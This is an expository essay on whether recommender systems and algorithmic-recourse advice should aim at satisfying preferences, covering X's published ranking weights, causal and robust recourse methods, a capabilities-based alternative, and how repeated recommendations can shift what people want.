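# Preference satisfaction and real freedom in recommender systems: when recommendations change what people want

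## What it means for a recommender to satisfy preferences

A recommender system, or recommender, is a computer system that selects a few items from a large collection and presents them to a particular person. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Recommenders also pick films on Netflix, songs on Spotify and possible partners on Tinder. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually doesn't need a query, so it is useful when people cannot know what to ask for. For example, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that nobody searches for news of an event they have not heard about.

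The usual test of a recommender is how well it gives people what they want. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test for the advice a person needs after an algorithm refuses her a loan, partly because advice can change what she wants. Entertainment recommenders raise a similar worry. If an app keeps offering a listener true-crime podcasts until she likes them, she then gets what she wants, but it is unclear whether the app has done her any good.

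### How a recommender ranks items

Most large recommenders work in four stages, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a quick, rough selection from what remains. A slower model scores each candidate for this person at this moment, and the scores determine the order. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen. According to Google, candidate generation on YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and scoring leaves about ten to show.

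The scoring stage is where a view of what people want enters the system. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this person will take a certain action on this item, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. Each w is a weight the company chose. The predictions are based mostly on the person's own behaviour and that of people with similar records.

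For a long time, outsiders could only guess at the weights big platforms used. In August 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published the weights for its "For You" feed. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language account of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to a post. The negative weights are much larger, at −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. X's developers added a note about this after some readers concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes.

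Here is how the sum works for two posts and one viewer, with X's weights and invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.088 | | 0.173 |

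Post B scores much higher because the viewer might reply to it, even though she is less likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, but even with that reduction Post B would still score higher, at 0.130.

Does the ranking give this viewer what she wants? That depends on which of her wants one has in mind.

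### Stated, revealed and second-order preferences

A man installs a video app to learn Spanish. When the app asks about his interests, he ticks "languages". That is his stated preference, which is what he says he wants when asked. Over the next month he watches four Spanish lessons and two hundred clips of car crashes. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest he wants, so by this record the man has a revealed preference for crashes. But he isn't pleased about this, and wishes he found the lessons gripping and the crashes boring. That wish is a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. Some authors call it a meta-preference.

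A stated preference can differ from a second-order one, though the two are easy to confuse because people who are asked what they want often describe the person they would like to be. The man in our example might have ticked "languages" only because it looked respectable, with no wish to change his habits.

Scores based on behaviour mostly track revealed preferences, and the philosopher Étienne Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that behaviour is a poor guide to what people endorse on reflection. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at the next for twelve seconds. The record would be the same whether he enjoyed the video and wanted more, thought such videos a waste of time but had his eye caught by this one, watched it out of hatred, or wasn't watching because his spouse had started talking to him. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist and philosopher Amartya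 Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices alone cannot establish what a person prefers. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is savouring it or ashamed of having bought another pack.

Brown's conclusion that present recommenders frustrate second-order preferences by design is a little too strong as a claim about every signal. Pressing "not interested" is a deliberate message, and X gives it a large weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed a similar weight on negative feedback in Twitter's earlier formula, because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. The same analysis found no sign that Twitter was then predicting how long a user would pause over a post, and approved of this too, since people pause over plenty of trash that they would never choose to share.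 X's current model, however, does predict long viewing.

There is evidence that what people do differs from what they say. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard scale of nineteen values that includes humility and hedonism. They then compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one drawn from accounts the person followed and the other selected by X's algorithm. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The mismatch appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. In the algorithm's published weights, a predicted reply counts ten times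 as much as a predicted like, so even a rare behaviour could affect what a feed shows.

Surveying people's values doesn't directly show which posts they want to see. A person can value tolerance and still sincerely want to read what bigots are writing. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, came closer to asking about the posts themselves. They compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

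The evidence for second-order preferences comes from people who restrain themselves. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. This behavior is hard to explain if people simply wanted the screen time they gave up.

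A recommender can still rank posts by what people say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed in which users set weights on values and the system orders posts by the values they express. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected the values they had asked for and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. So "giving people what they want" describes several different systems, and a designer has to pick one.

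### Why preference satisfaction appeals

The philosophical argument for making preference satisfaction of any kind the goal is based on a theory of well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person rather than merely useful to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* sorts such theories into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasant experience. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. According to desire theories, also called preference-satisfaction theories, an outcome is better for a person the more it fulfils her preferences.

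The "experience machine" thought experiment shows how the desire theory differs from hedonism. The machine would give you a life of pleasant, perfectly convincing experiences while you lay in a laboratory. Most people recoil from the offer, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) says the main reason is that they want to do things in the real world, not just seem to do them. On the desire theory, your life goes better when what you want actually happens. If a woman wants her brother abroad to recover from an illness and he does, her preference is satisfied and her life has gone better in that respect, even if she never hears of it and feels nothing.

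Earlier welfare economists located ultimate value in states of mind and used people's desires as an indirect way to measure it. Later ones, according to the handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory*, dropped the states of mind and took well-being to be the satisfaction of preferences. The economist John Harsanyi's version, which he called the principle of preference autonomy, holds that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". De Vita quotes this line in *Individual preferences and social justice* and finds it disturbing, but reports that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics.

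The two positions are easy to confuse, but the difference between them matters when preferences change. If preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, changing them may only make that evidence better or worse. But if having her preferences satisfied is itself what is good for her, then whoever changes them also changes what is good for her.

The theory appeals to recommender designers partly because it respects differences between people. If one user's ideal evening is opera and another's is wrestling, the designer need not rank the two. The theory also spares designers from telling millions of strangers what is good for them. A case from Stray and colleagues shows why that restraint is valuable. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm people in her position. Anyone who thinks the platform may or must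 withhold dieting videos she has asked for has to defend a judgement about her good against her expressed wish, and has to rely on a guess about her health.

Preference satisfaction is also attractive for a practical reason, because an automated system needs something to optimise and a record of choices is already available. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, observe that computer scientists have traditionally described the task as "finding good items", where a good item is one that matches the user's preferences. They consider this description close to the economist's idea of revealed preference, and note that it leaves out where the preferences came from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context.

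The theory gives only limited support to actual feeds. Deriving X's formula from Harsanyi's principle requires assuming that choices reveal preferences, that replies and copied links are choices of the relevant kind, and that a copied link is worth forty likes to the person who copies it. Nothing in the theory supports the last assumption. Social Media Today offers a simpler explanation for that weight, which is that X wants people to share its posts elsewhere. A critic of engagement ranking may therefore accept preference satisfaction as a goal and object only that the platforms do it badly. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's objection, by contrast, would apply even to a system that identified preferences perfectly.

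### Recourse as a recommendation problem

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing things she can change. If a bank's model refuses her a loan and she could reverse the refusal by paying off some debt, she has recourse. The idea grew out of counterfactual explanation, a technique that makes small changes to a model's inputs until the output changes. The result is a statement such as "if you had less debt, the loan would have been approved". Because such a statement seems to both explain the refusal and suggest a remedy, most researchers have treated recourse as a kind of explanation.

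Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use examples to distinguish explanation from recourse. "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" may explain a refusal well, but nobody can act on it. They also cite work on data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In that work, race was among the features whose change would most often have reversed a person's risk category. This is important to know about a model but useless as advice. Advice can also offer recourse without explaining the decision. Suppose an applicant's age was the main reason for her refusal, but clearing a debt would still get the loan approved. Advice about the debt gives her recourse but hides the main reason she was refused. Offered as an explanation, it would mislead her and might conceal discrimination.

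On their account, recourse means picking a few actions for one person out of a very large number, which is what a recommender does. Treating recourse as recommendation changes what an engineer looks for. To give advice, the engineer has to ask what this applicant could manage. The best advice may be very different from the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is what the engineer would look for to explain the decision. How to explain the advice to the applicant is a separate question that comes afterwards.

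It also raises the question of what makes a recommendation good, and here they reject preference satisfaction, for two main reasons. People can prefer things that they have no way of obtaining, so advice that matches a preference may be of no use to them. And advice can itself alter preferences, as when an applicant learns how hard the road to a loan would be and decides she no longer wants one, which makes her preferences "a moving target". They propose to judge recommendations instead by capabilities, a capability being the real freedom to achieve something, whether or not one chooses to. (They have a further complaint, that the preference standard is too individualistic to take account of social constraints.)

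Sullivan and Verreault-Julien propose capabilities as a standard for systems meant to give people recourse, and they call the approach a worthy contender. They borrow methods from research on ordinary recommenders, such as ways to make a list more varied, to improve advice to people whom a model has turned down. They do not apply the capability standard to recommenders for films, news or shopping, and anyone who wants to do so has to argue for it.

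The cases differ in ways that matter to both objections. A refused applicant has a known goal, which may take her months or years to reach. A viewer choosing a film often has no definite goal and can immediately watch nearly anything on the list, so the complaint about preferences she cannot act on applies less strongly. But she will return repeatedly to a list that depends partly on what she watched before. If recommendations do change what people want, repeated film recommendations have far more chances to do so than a single letter from a bank.

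## Preferences that a person cannot act on

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's first objection to preference satisfaction is that advice can match a preference and still be useless. They illustrate this with a case like that of a woman born in Canada to Canadian parents who wants to become President of the United States. The US Constitution reserves the office for natural-born citizens, so nothing she does can make her eligible.

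Most obstacles are less absolute than a constitutional rule. Advice is actionable if the person receiving it has the power to carry it out, and they may lack that power for several reasons.

### Four obstacles to acting on advice

Some features of a person, such as race or place of birth, cannot change, and age can only increase. A designer can exclude advice to change these features with a single rule for all users. The would-be President faces an obstacle of this sort, which makes her case vivid but also the easiest for an engineer to handle.

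A credit score changes only as a result of other things, such as repaying debts. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) calls such a feature mutable but non-actionable. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) nonetheless gives "increase your credit score by 50 points" as an example of an actionable way forward, but an applicant who receives this advice still has to find out what would raise her score.

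Other changes are possible for most people but not for a particular person now. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, point out that earlier work treated having a savings account as something a person can change, though an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open one. It treated debt the same way, though an American with a large, high-interest student loan may never manage to pay it down, and US law rarely lets bankruptcy cancel student debt. Changes that a person could make separately may also be impossible together. Someone could study for a master's degree or work overtime to clear her debts, but she could hardly do both in the same year.

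Finally, a person may be able to follow the advice only by taking a great risk or making a great sacrifice. A prospective pilot with weak eyesight might qualify after risky eye surgery. The advice is correct and he could act on it, but few people would blame him for refusing.

### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Engineers usually treat the search for recourse as an optimisation problem. In the version that Karimi and colleagues take from earlier work by Ustun and colleagues, the task is to

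find the δ that minimises cost(δ; x)

such that h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), x + δ ∈ P and δ ∈ F.

Here x is the list of the applicant's features that the model uses, such as her salary, savings and age. The change to that list is δ, so x + δ is her list afterwards. The model h returns yes or no, and the first condition requires the answer to flip. P is the set of plausible profiles, which excludes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. F is the set of feasible changes, from which a designer can exclude a change of race or a drop in age. The solution is the change that meets all these conditions at the lowest cost, where cost stands for the effort it takes.

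The advice therefore depends on how someone measures effort. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a university that admits applicants by a formula with two ingredients, the score on a standardised test (the SAT) and the grade point average from school:

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × grades/3 ≥ 1

A student with a test score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 scores 0.9 overall, which is too low for admission. She could get in by gaining 300 test points or 0.6 of a grade point. If a tenth of a grade point takes as much effort as 10 test points, raising her grades is easier, because it takes as much effort as gaining 60 test points. (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mistakenly calculate this as 600 and so recommend retaking the test.) If a tenth of a grade point takes as much effort as 100 test points, the correct figure is 600 and retaking the test is easier. Students differ in which they find easier,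 so a system that assumes the same trade-off for all of them will give some the wrong advice.

### Why a changed input is not yet an action

The formula describes the feature values the applicant needs, but not how she can reach them. This matters because features affect one another, so she cannot adjust each one separately. Karimi and colleagues argue that a system has to take these effects into account before it recommends anything.

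Their main example is a lender that approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, so her total under this formula is $200,000. If salary and savings were independent, she would need either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 to her savings, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so she needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

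To calculate this, Karimi and colleagues replace the change δ with an action, and x + δ with the profile that results once the action has had its effects. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. The 30% rule predicts savings of $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than expected.
2. Set her salary to the new value, $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary and keep her extra $2,500. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

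Advice that ignores causes can also fail outright. Suppose a model predicts that a rice-growing team would get a better yield from a higher field. If the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, the higher field will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not improve at all.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the older method's advice was, in effect, to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, following the older method's advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method's with one type of model, and 65% more with another.

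These savings are only as reliable as the measure of effort, which counts a change as a fraction of each feature's range. By that measure, the $10,000 raise in the lending example takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000, which many employees would dispute. The method also needs a causal model, a set of equations for which features affect which others and by how much. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien doubt that such a model can include every obstacle a person faces. A woman may dismiss advice to get more education because her community would frown on it, and an equation linking education to income would leave out that disapproval.

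### Whether people can carry out the advice

One remedy is to give each applicant her own set of feasible changes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking her which features she cannot change before computing any advice. She can also rank the others by difficulty. The researchers tested how much usable advice remains as people rule features out. They used artificial loan data modelled on the German records, with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount.

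| Features the applicant can change | Exhaustive search: advice reverses the decision | Fast method: advice reverses the decision | Fast method: resulting profile is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search allows only plausible profiles, so it increasingly fails to find advice that works. The fast method, a trained neural network, treats plausibility as a goal rather than a strict condition. It still finds changes that would flip the decision, but more and more of them lead to profiles that are less likely, based on the data, than the applicant's original profile. The average effort needed to follow working advice rises only modestly. An engineer who watched only that average could miss the problem, because it leaves out applicants for whom no advice works.

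Budde and colleagues had no representative data on what real applicants can change, so they drew the constraints at random. Real constraints probably cluster, because someone who cannot raise her income often cannot raise her savings either. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of how many real applicants have recourse, but it does show how fast options can disappear even after a designer has excluded race and age.

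There is less evidence on whether people would be willing to follow such advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used AI models as stand-ins for people. Two models rated their willingness to carry out 200 plans for 39 rejected loan applicants. Each plan would have reversed the rejection. Plans with smaller changes tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.50 for both models. If people respond similarly, the size of a change only loosely predicts whether someone will make it. That is a big assumption, because the models will never have to repay a loan.

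Studies suggest that people often follow recourse advice imprecisely and inconsistently, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of work by Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues. An applicant who needs to save $5,000 may manage $4,800, and advice that asks for only the minimum leaves no margin for that. Pawelczyk and colleagues developed a method for finding advice that is likely to work despite such deviations.

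### Advice that expires

Even someone who carries out every step perfectly needs time, and the rules may change before she finishes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano explain that this is so damaging because people make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family. If the bank refuses the loan and she cannot get the decision reversed, the whole plan fails.

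Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe recourse as a robust good, an idea they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A robust good benefits a person in actual circumstances and in many others that could arise. A friend, for example, is on your side now and would still be if you ran into trouble. Similarly, a person with recourse can get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of circumstances, and if she knows this she can plan years ahead. This matters most to people with little to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a US survey in which 46% of adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something.

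Advice gives no security if it stops working before anyone can finish following it. For example, a student learns the grades she needs to enter a computer science course and spends a year retaking classes, then finds that the university has raised the required grades.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. Their example is Alice, who is refused a loan and advised to get a degree. They assume that the decision rule stays fixed while people's circumstances drift, for instance through inflation. If the drift works against her, the change she needs grows every month, so a degree that would have been just enough when she enrolled no longer qualifies her when she graduates. Adding a safety margin to the advice helps for a while, but they prove that any fixed margin will be too small for some combination of trend and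 delay. Asking for new advice when she returns doesn't solve the problem, because following it will take time too. Their own method forecasts how her circumstances will change and chooses advice to suit those future circumstances, so it depends on a good forecast.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how much advice still works as the model keeps changing. They started with "robust" advice, which engineers design to withstand a change of model, and then updated the model on 2,000 new cases from artificial data. When the boundary between yes and no rotated steadily, only 29% of the advice still worked with one type of model and 35% with another. In the mildest setting, nearly all of it still worked. How long advice lasts therefore depends heavily on how conditions change, and artificial data cannot show how fast real lending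 rules change. Kostrzewa and colleagues kept at least 95% of the advice valid by adjusting it slightly whenever necessary. But adjusted advice gives an applicant a new instruction, and someone halfway through a degree can't switch to a different one by making a slight adjustment.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. Suppose a bank tells refused applicants to open a second savings account, and many do so without becoming more likely to repay. Once the bank retrains its model on their records, a second account no longer predicts repayment, and the next person to follow the advice may be refused. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard that rules this out. If the original model would have approved an applicant who followed the advice, the updated model must too, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed it.

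Robust advice requires the applicant to do more now in case the rules change later. Ganesh and colleagues tested three methods for producing it in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. The more reliably the advice survived an update, the more it tended to push people towards profiles typical of the majority, and the more the effort required differed between demographic groups. They argue that the lender should share the burden. At each update it could train several equally accurate models and use the one under which the most past advice still works. If one applicant's advice would work under a randomly chosen model with probability p, the chance that it works under at least one of k models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and three models, that is 87.5%. But the lender can use only one model for everybody, and the one under which this applicant's advice works may invalidate someone else's.

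Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a simpler approach, borrowed from law. The lender would put an expiry date on its advice and approve anyone who meets the conditions by then, even if the rules have become stricter for others. This requires no forecast, though the lender takes the loss if its old rules were too lenient. It would work only if the institution that makes the decision also gives the advice.

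### Does the objection reach preference satisfaction itself?

A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that advice a person cannot follow fulfils none of her preferences, so on the desire theory it does her no good. A guide to running for President does not fulfil the Canadian's ambition, and it wastes time that she would presumably prefer not to waste. Alice, likewise, did not get the loan she wanted. A desire theorist can therefore condemn both pieces of advice without relying on the capability approach.

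This reply succeeds against the President example, but the example still discredits judging a recommendation by how closely it matches what someone wants. Suppose a job site keeps showing hospital posts to a woman who wants to work as a nurse, in a country that does not recognise her foreign qualification. She clicks on every one, so the recommendations score very well on the usual measures, but no hospital can hire her. A designer who took her preference seriously would count the jobs she got rather than the clicks, and would soon recommend a conversion course. The recourse formula already allows for this, since the cost function can reflect what she prefers while F excludes what she cannot do.

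Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also make a stronger claim, which this reply does not answer. They hold that the freedom to realise a preference matters for recourse, rather than its satisfaction. Two borrowers might both get their loans, though only one of them could have had a refusal reversed. Their preferences for a loan are equally satisfied, but only that borrower has the robust good that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe.

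A preference theorist can explain part of this difference, since most people want security and the second borrower does worse on average across the ways things might have gone. The difficult case is a person who does not want the option and would never use it, perhaps because she has adjusted her wants to a life without it. Accounts of well-being differ on whether the option is still good for her, and the example of the Canadian's hopeless ambition does not settle the question.

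### Who decides that advice is too hard?

The pilot with weak eyesight raises a different problem, because he could follow the advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry that offering someone an extremely burdensome remedy implies that he has only himself to blame if he declines it. They point to research by Case and Deaton that connects despair with deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcoholism among middle-aged white Americans. That research is only distantly related to a letter from a licensing authority, but the worry about blame is reasonable without it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose a limit on how burdensome a recommendation can be, above which a system should not make it.

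Sullivan and Verreault-Julien urge caution about leaving out options that seem too hard for a person. A designer seldom knows enough about a person to judge what is too hard for her, and leaving out an option may deprive her of something she could have managed or lead her to believe that she is incapable of it.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would still tell the person about the difficult route, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In their sample message, the system tells the person that recourse does not seem feasible, but it also describes the easiest way to get a better decision and leaves them free to try it. The remaining dispute is over telling the person that this route is "probably too onerous for you to pursue", because someone who could have managed it might believe the system and not try.

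It would be better to state the time, money and risk involved and leave out the verdict. The pilot could then decide about the surgery for himself, and an honest description of its dangers would be unlikely to imply that he was at fault for refusing. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also suggest counting how often even the least demanding route exceeds the limit, since a high count would point to problems that individuals cannot fix. An institution can keep that count without telling any applicant what she cannot achieve.

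Budde and colleagues propose asking people in advance what they can change. This leaves the judgement to the applicant, who can also be wrong. In their exhaustive search, the share of people with working advice fell from 54% to 22% when they could change only one feature instead of two. An applicant who wrongly thinks she can't change one feature could therefore lose her only way to a loan and never learn that it existed. A system could reduce this risk by showing her what she would gain if she reconsidered.

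The difficulty remains if capabilities are the standard. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept that some advice is possible to follow but so burdensome that it falls outside a person's capabilities. Anyone who applies their standard must therefore decide how much hardship an option can involve and still count as open. The pilot's own view of the surgery is evidence about whether it is too burdensome for him, though on their account he could be mistaken about what he is able to do.

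## How recommendations change what people want

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's second objection to preference satisfaction is that advice can change what a person wants. In their loan example, suppose an adviser tries to satisfy the applicant's wish for a loan by telling her that she could reverse the refusal with two years of evening work. The advice leads her to decide that she no longer wants the loan.

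The case is a weaker objection to the preference standard than it seems, because it involves the mildest of several kinds of preference change. New information can lead a person to give up a means while keeping her aim. She can form a preference about something she had no view on before. Her tastes can also shift because she keeps seeing or hearing the same sort of thing.

### New information about a means

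The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch to another kind, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call a preference like hers derived, because it depends on a belief and a more fundamental preference.

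They use a university application to show how such preferences work. Suppose that applying and getting in is worth 20 to a student, applying and failing is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If her chance of admission is 40%, applying is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she prefers to apply. If she then learns that the chance is really 30%, applying is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she prefers not to apply, even though a place at the university is worth as much to her as before.

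The loan case works in the same way. The applicant presumably wanted the loan for something, such as a home, and she also valued her evenings. She learned from the advice how many evenings she would have to give up for the home. Judged by these more fundamental preferences, the advice served her well, since it kept her from a commitment she would have regretted. Counting only approved loans would be a faulty measure, because the bank would record this case as a failure and have a reason to hide how hard the route is. The advice also meets the capability standard, because the route was open to her and she was free to decline it, so the case gives us little reason to choose one standard over the other.

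We can judge even bad advice of this kind by the wish it was meant to serve. If the bank described only the hardest route and she gave up, she would still want the home, and we could say that the advice had served that wish badly. But if she stopped wanting a home because it seemed out of reach, she would have an adaptive preference, which raises problems of its own.

### Forming a preference for the first time

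People often have no existing preference that a recommender could find. Someone choosing from a streaming service seldom has a ranking of everything on it, and Strohmaier and Messerli count settling on a ranking as a preference change.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies how shopping assistants built on language models deal with people new to a product. One example is a novice hiker looking for boots. She can state her size, budget and colour, but not how deep the lugs on the sole should be, because she has never heard of lugs. Asking her more questions won't help until somebody explains what lugs do.

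Saracay and colleagues borrow a classification of product features from economics. A buyer already has a view on search features, such as price, and only needs to be asked. For experience features, she has to see examples before she knows what she likes. Credence features require knowledge she lacks, so she needs an explanation. They tested the idea by asking 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioning each about ten features. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Participants differed in which features they needed examples for and which they needed explained.

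Any non-empty written answer counted as a stated preference, and nobody checked whether people still held that preference a week later or would have paid for what they said they wanted.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers based on real customers' records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item and starts aware of only a few of her preferences. The assistant talks with her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She chooses one using only the preferences she has formed by then. The assistant succeeds if she picks the target, so it has to find the right item and teach her enough to recognise it.

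The five models tested did badly, though newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help her form them. The best result in any of the three domains was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. Overall, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when it could learn every preference by asking, and in 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

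As a crude fix, the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete lists of their features, which raised its success rate from 36% to 46%. Shoppers who knew all their own preferences and saw full descriptions picked the target more often than the models ranked it first.

CoShop is of limited use for studying how preferences form. A shopper's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and her preferred value for each feature is whatever that item has. The conversation can uncover these preferences but not change them. If an assistant talked her into a different sweater that she came to love just as much, CoShop would count it as a failure. The benchmark needs a fixed target because there would otherwise be no right answer to score against. Saracay and colleagues also assume that shoppers never revise a preference once formed, though they acknowledge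 that real people are less stable.

Some real preferences have no right answer to discover. The right width for the hiker's boots depends largely on her feet, so an assistant that explains width helps her towards an aim she already has, much as the bank's advice did. But no similar fact determines which colours she will come to like. If one assistant shows her mostly red boots and another mostly green, she may end up with different favourites and be equally pleased. The preference standard gives no basis for judging which assistant did better, because she had no preference about colour until they influenced her.

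### Tastes that shift with exposure

The problem is greater when a person loses an existing taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tires of her favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand, without having learned anything new about the mustard.

Some economists have doubted that people's fundamental preferences ever change. Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If they were right, a recommender could change what people choose but never what they fundamentally want, and the moving-target problem would mostly disappear. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three ways to model apparent changes in preference. The first allows only a person's information to change, the second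 also allows her prior beliefs to change, and the third, the most general, allows her fundamental desires to change too.

We can probably always describe a change of taste as a change in something else. If an app offers a listener true-crime podcasts until she likes them, we could say that she always wanted enjoyable listening and has merely learned where to find it. But a preference that general can't help us judge the app, because any feed she ends up enjoying will satisfy it, including one she enjoys because it changed her. To tell a good feed from a bad one, we need to consider her more specific tastes, which are what the app changed.

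Preference satisfaction is a difficult standard to apply here because the new feed is poor by her old tastes but excellent by her new ones. In the loan case we could appeal to an aim that the applicant kept, but here there may be no aim that settles the matter. A recommender might even score better by changing her tastes than by serving the ones she had.

One could look for something more stable in her commitments and values. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals, identity and abstract values. A new taste in podcasts may leave the deeper layers unchanged, in which case they can serve as a standard. But Kanwal and Tran review evidence that all four layers change, at different speeds. They conclude that designers should think less about satisfying preferences and more about governing how systems influence them.

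### The feedback loop

A single list of podcasts will rarely change anyone's taste, but a recommender repeats the same process, often many times a day:

1. The recommender scores the available items and shows the person a few of them.
2. She chooses from what she sees, or finds something by herself.
3. Her choice may change what she wants next.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the record of choices, and the retrained model selects the next items.

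The third step depends on a two-way relation between behaviour and preference: people do things because they like them, but they also come to like things because they have done them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues put this relation at the centre of their account in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people who had chosen between two options later valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as it probably is for someone scrolling through a list of films she has never heard of.

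The loop can also run without the third step. Suppose a listener likes music and true crime equally, and her first list happens to contain six crime podcasts and four music programmes. If she picks at random, about 60% of her plays will be crime. A model trained on that record will estimate that she slightly prefers crime and may offer her seven crime podcasts in the next ten. Her plays then rise to about 70% crime, which seems to confirm the estimate even though her taste has not changed.

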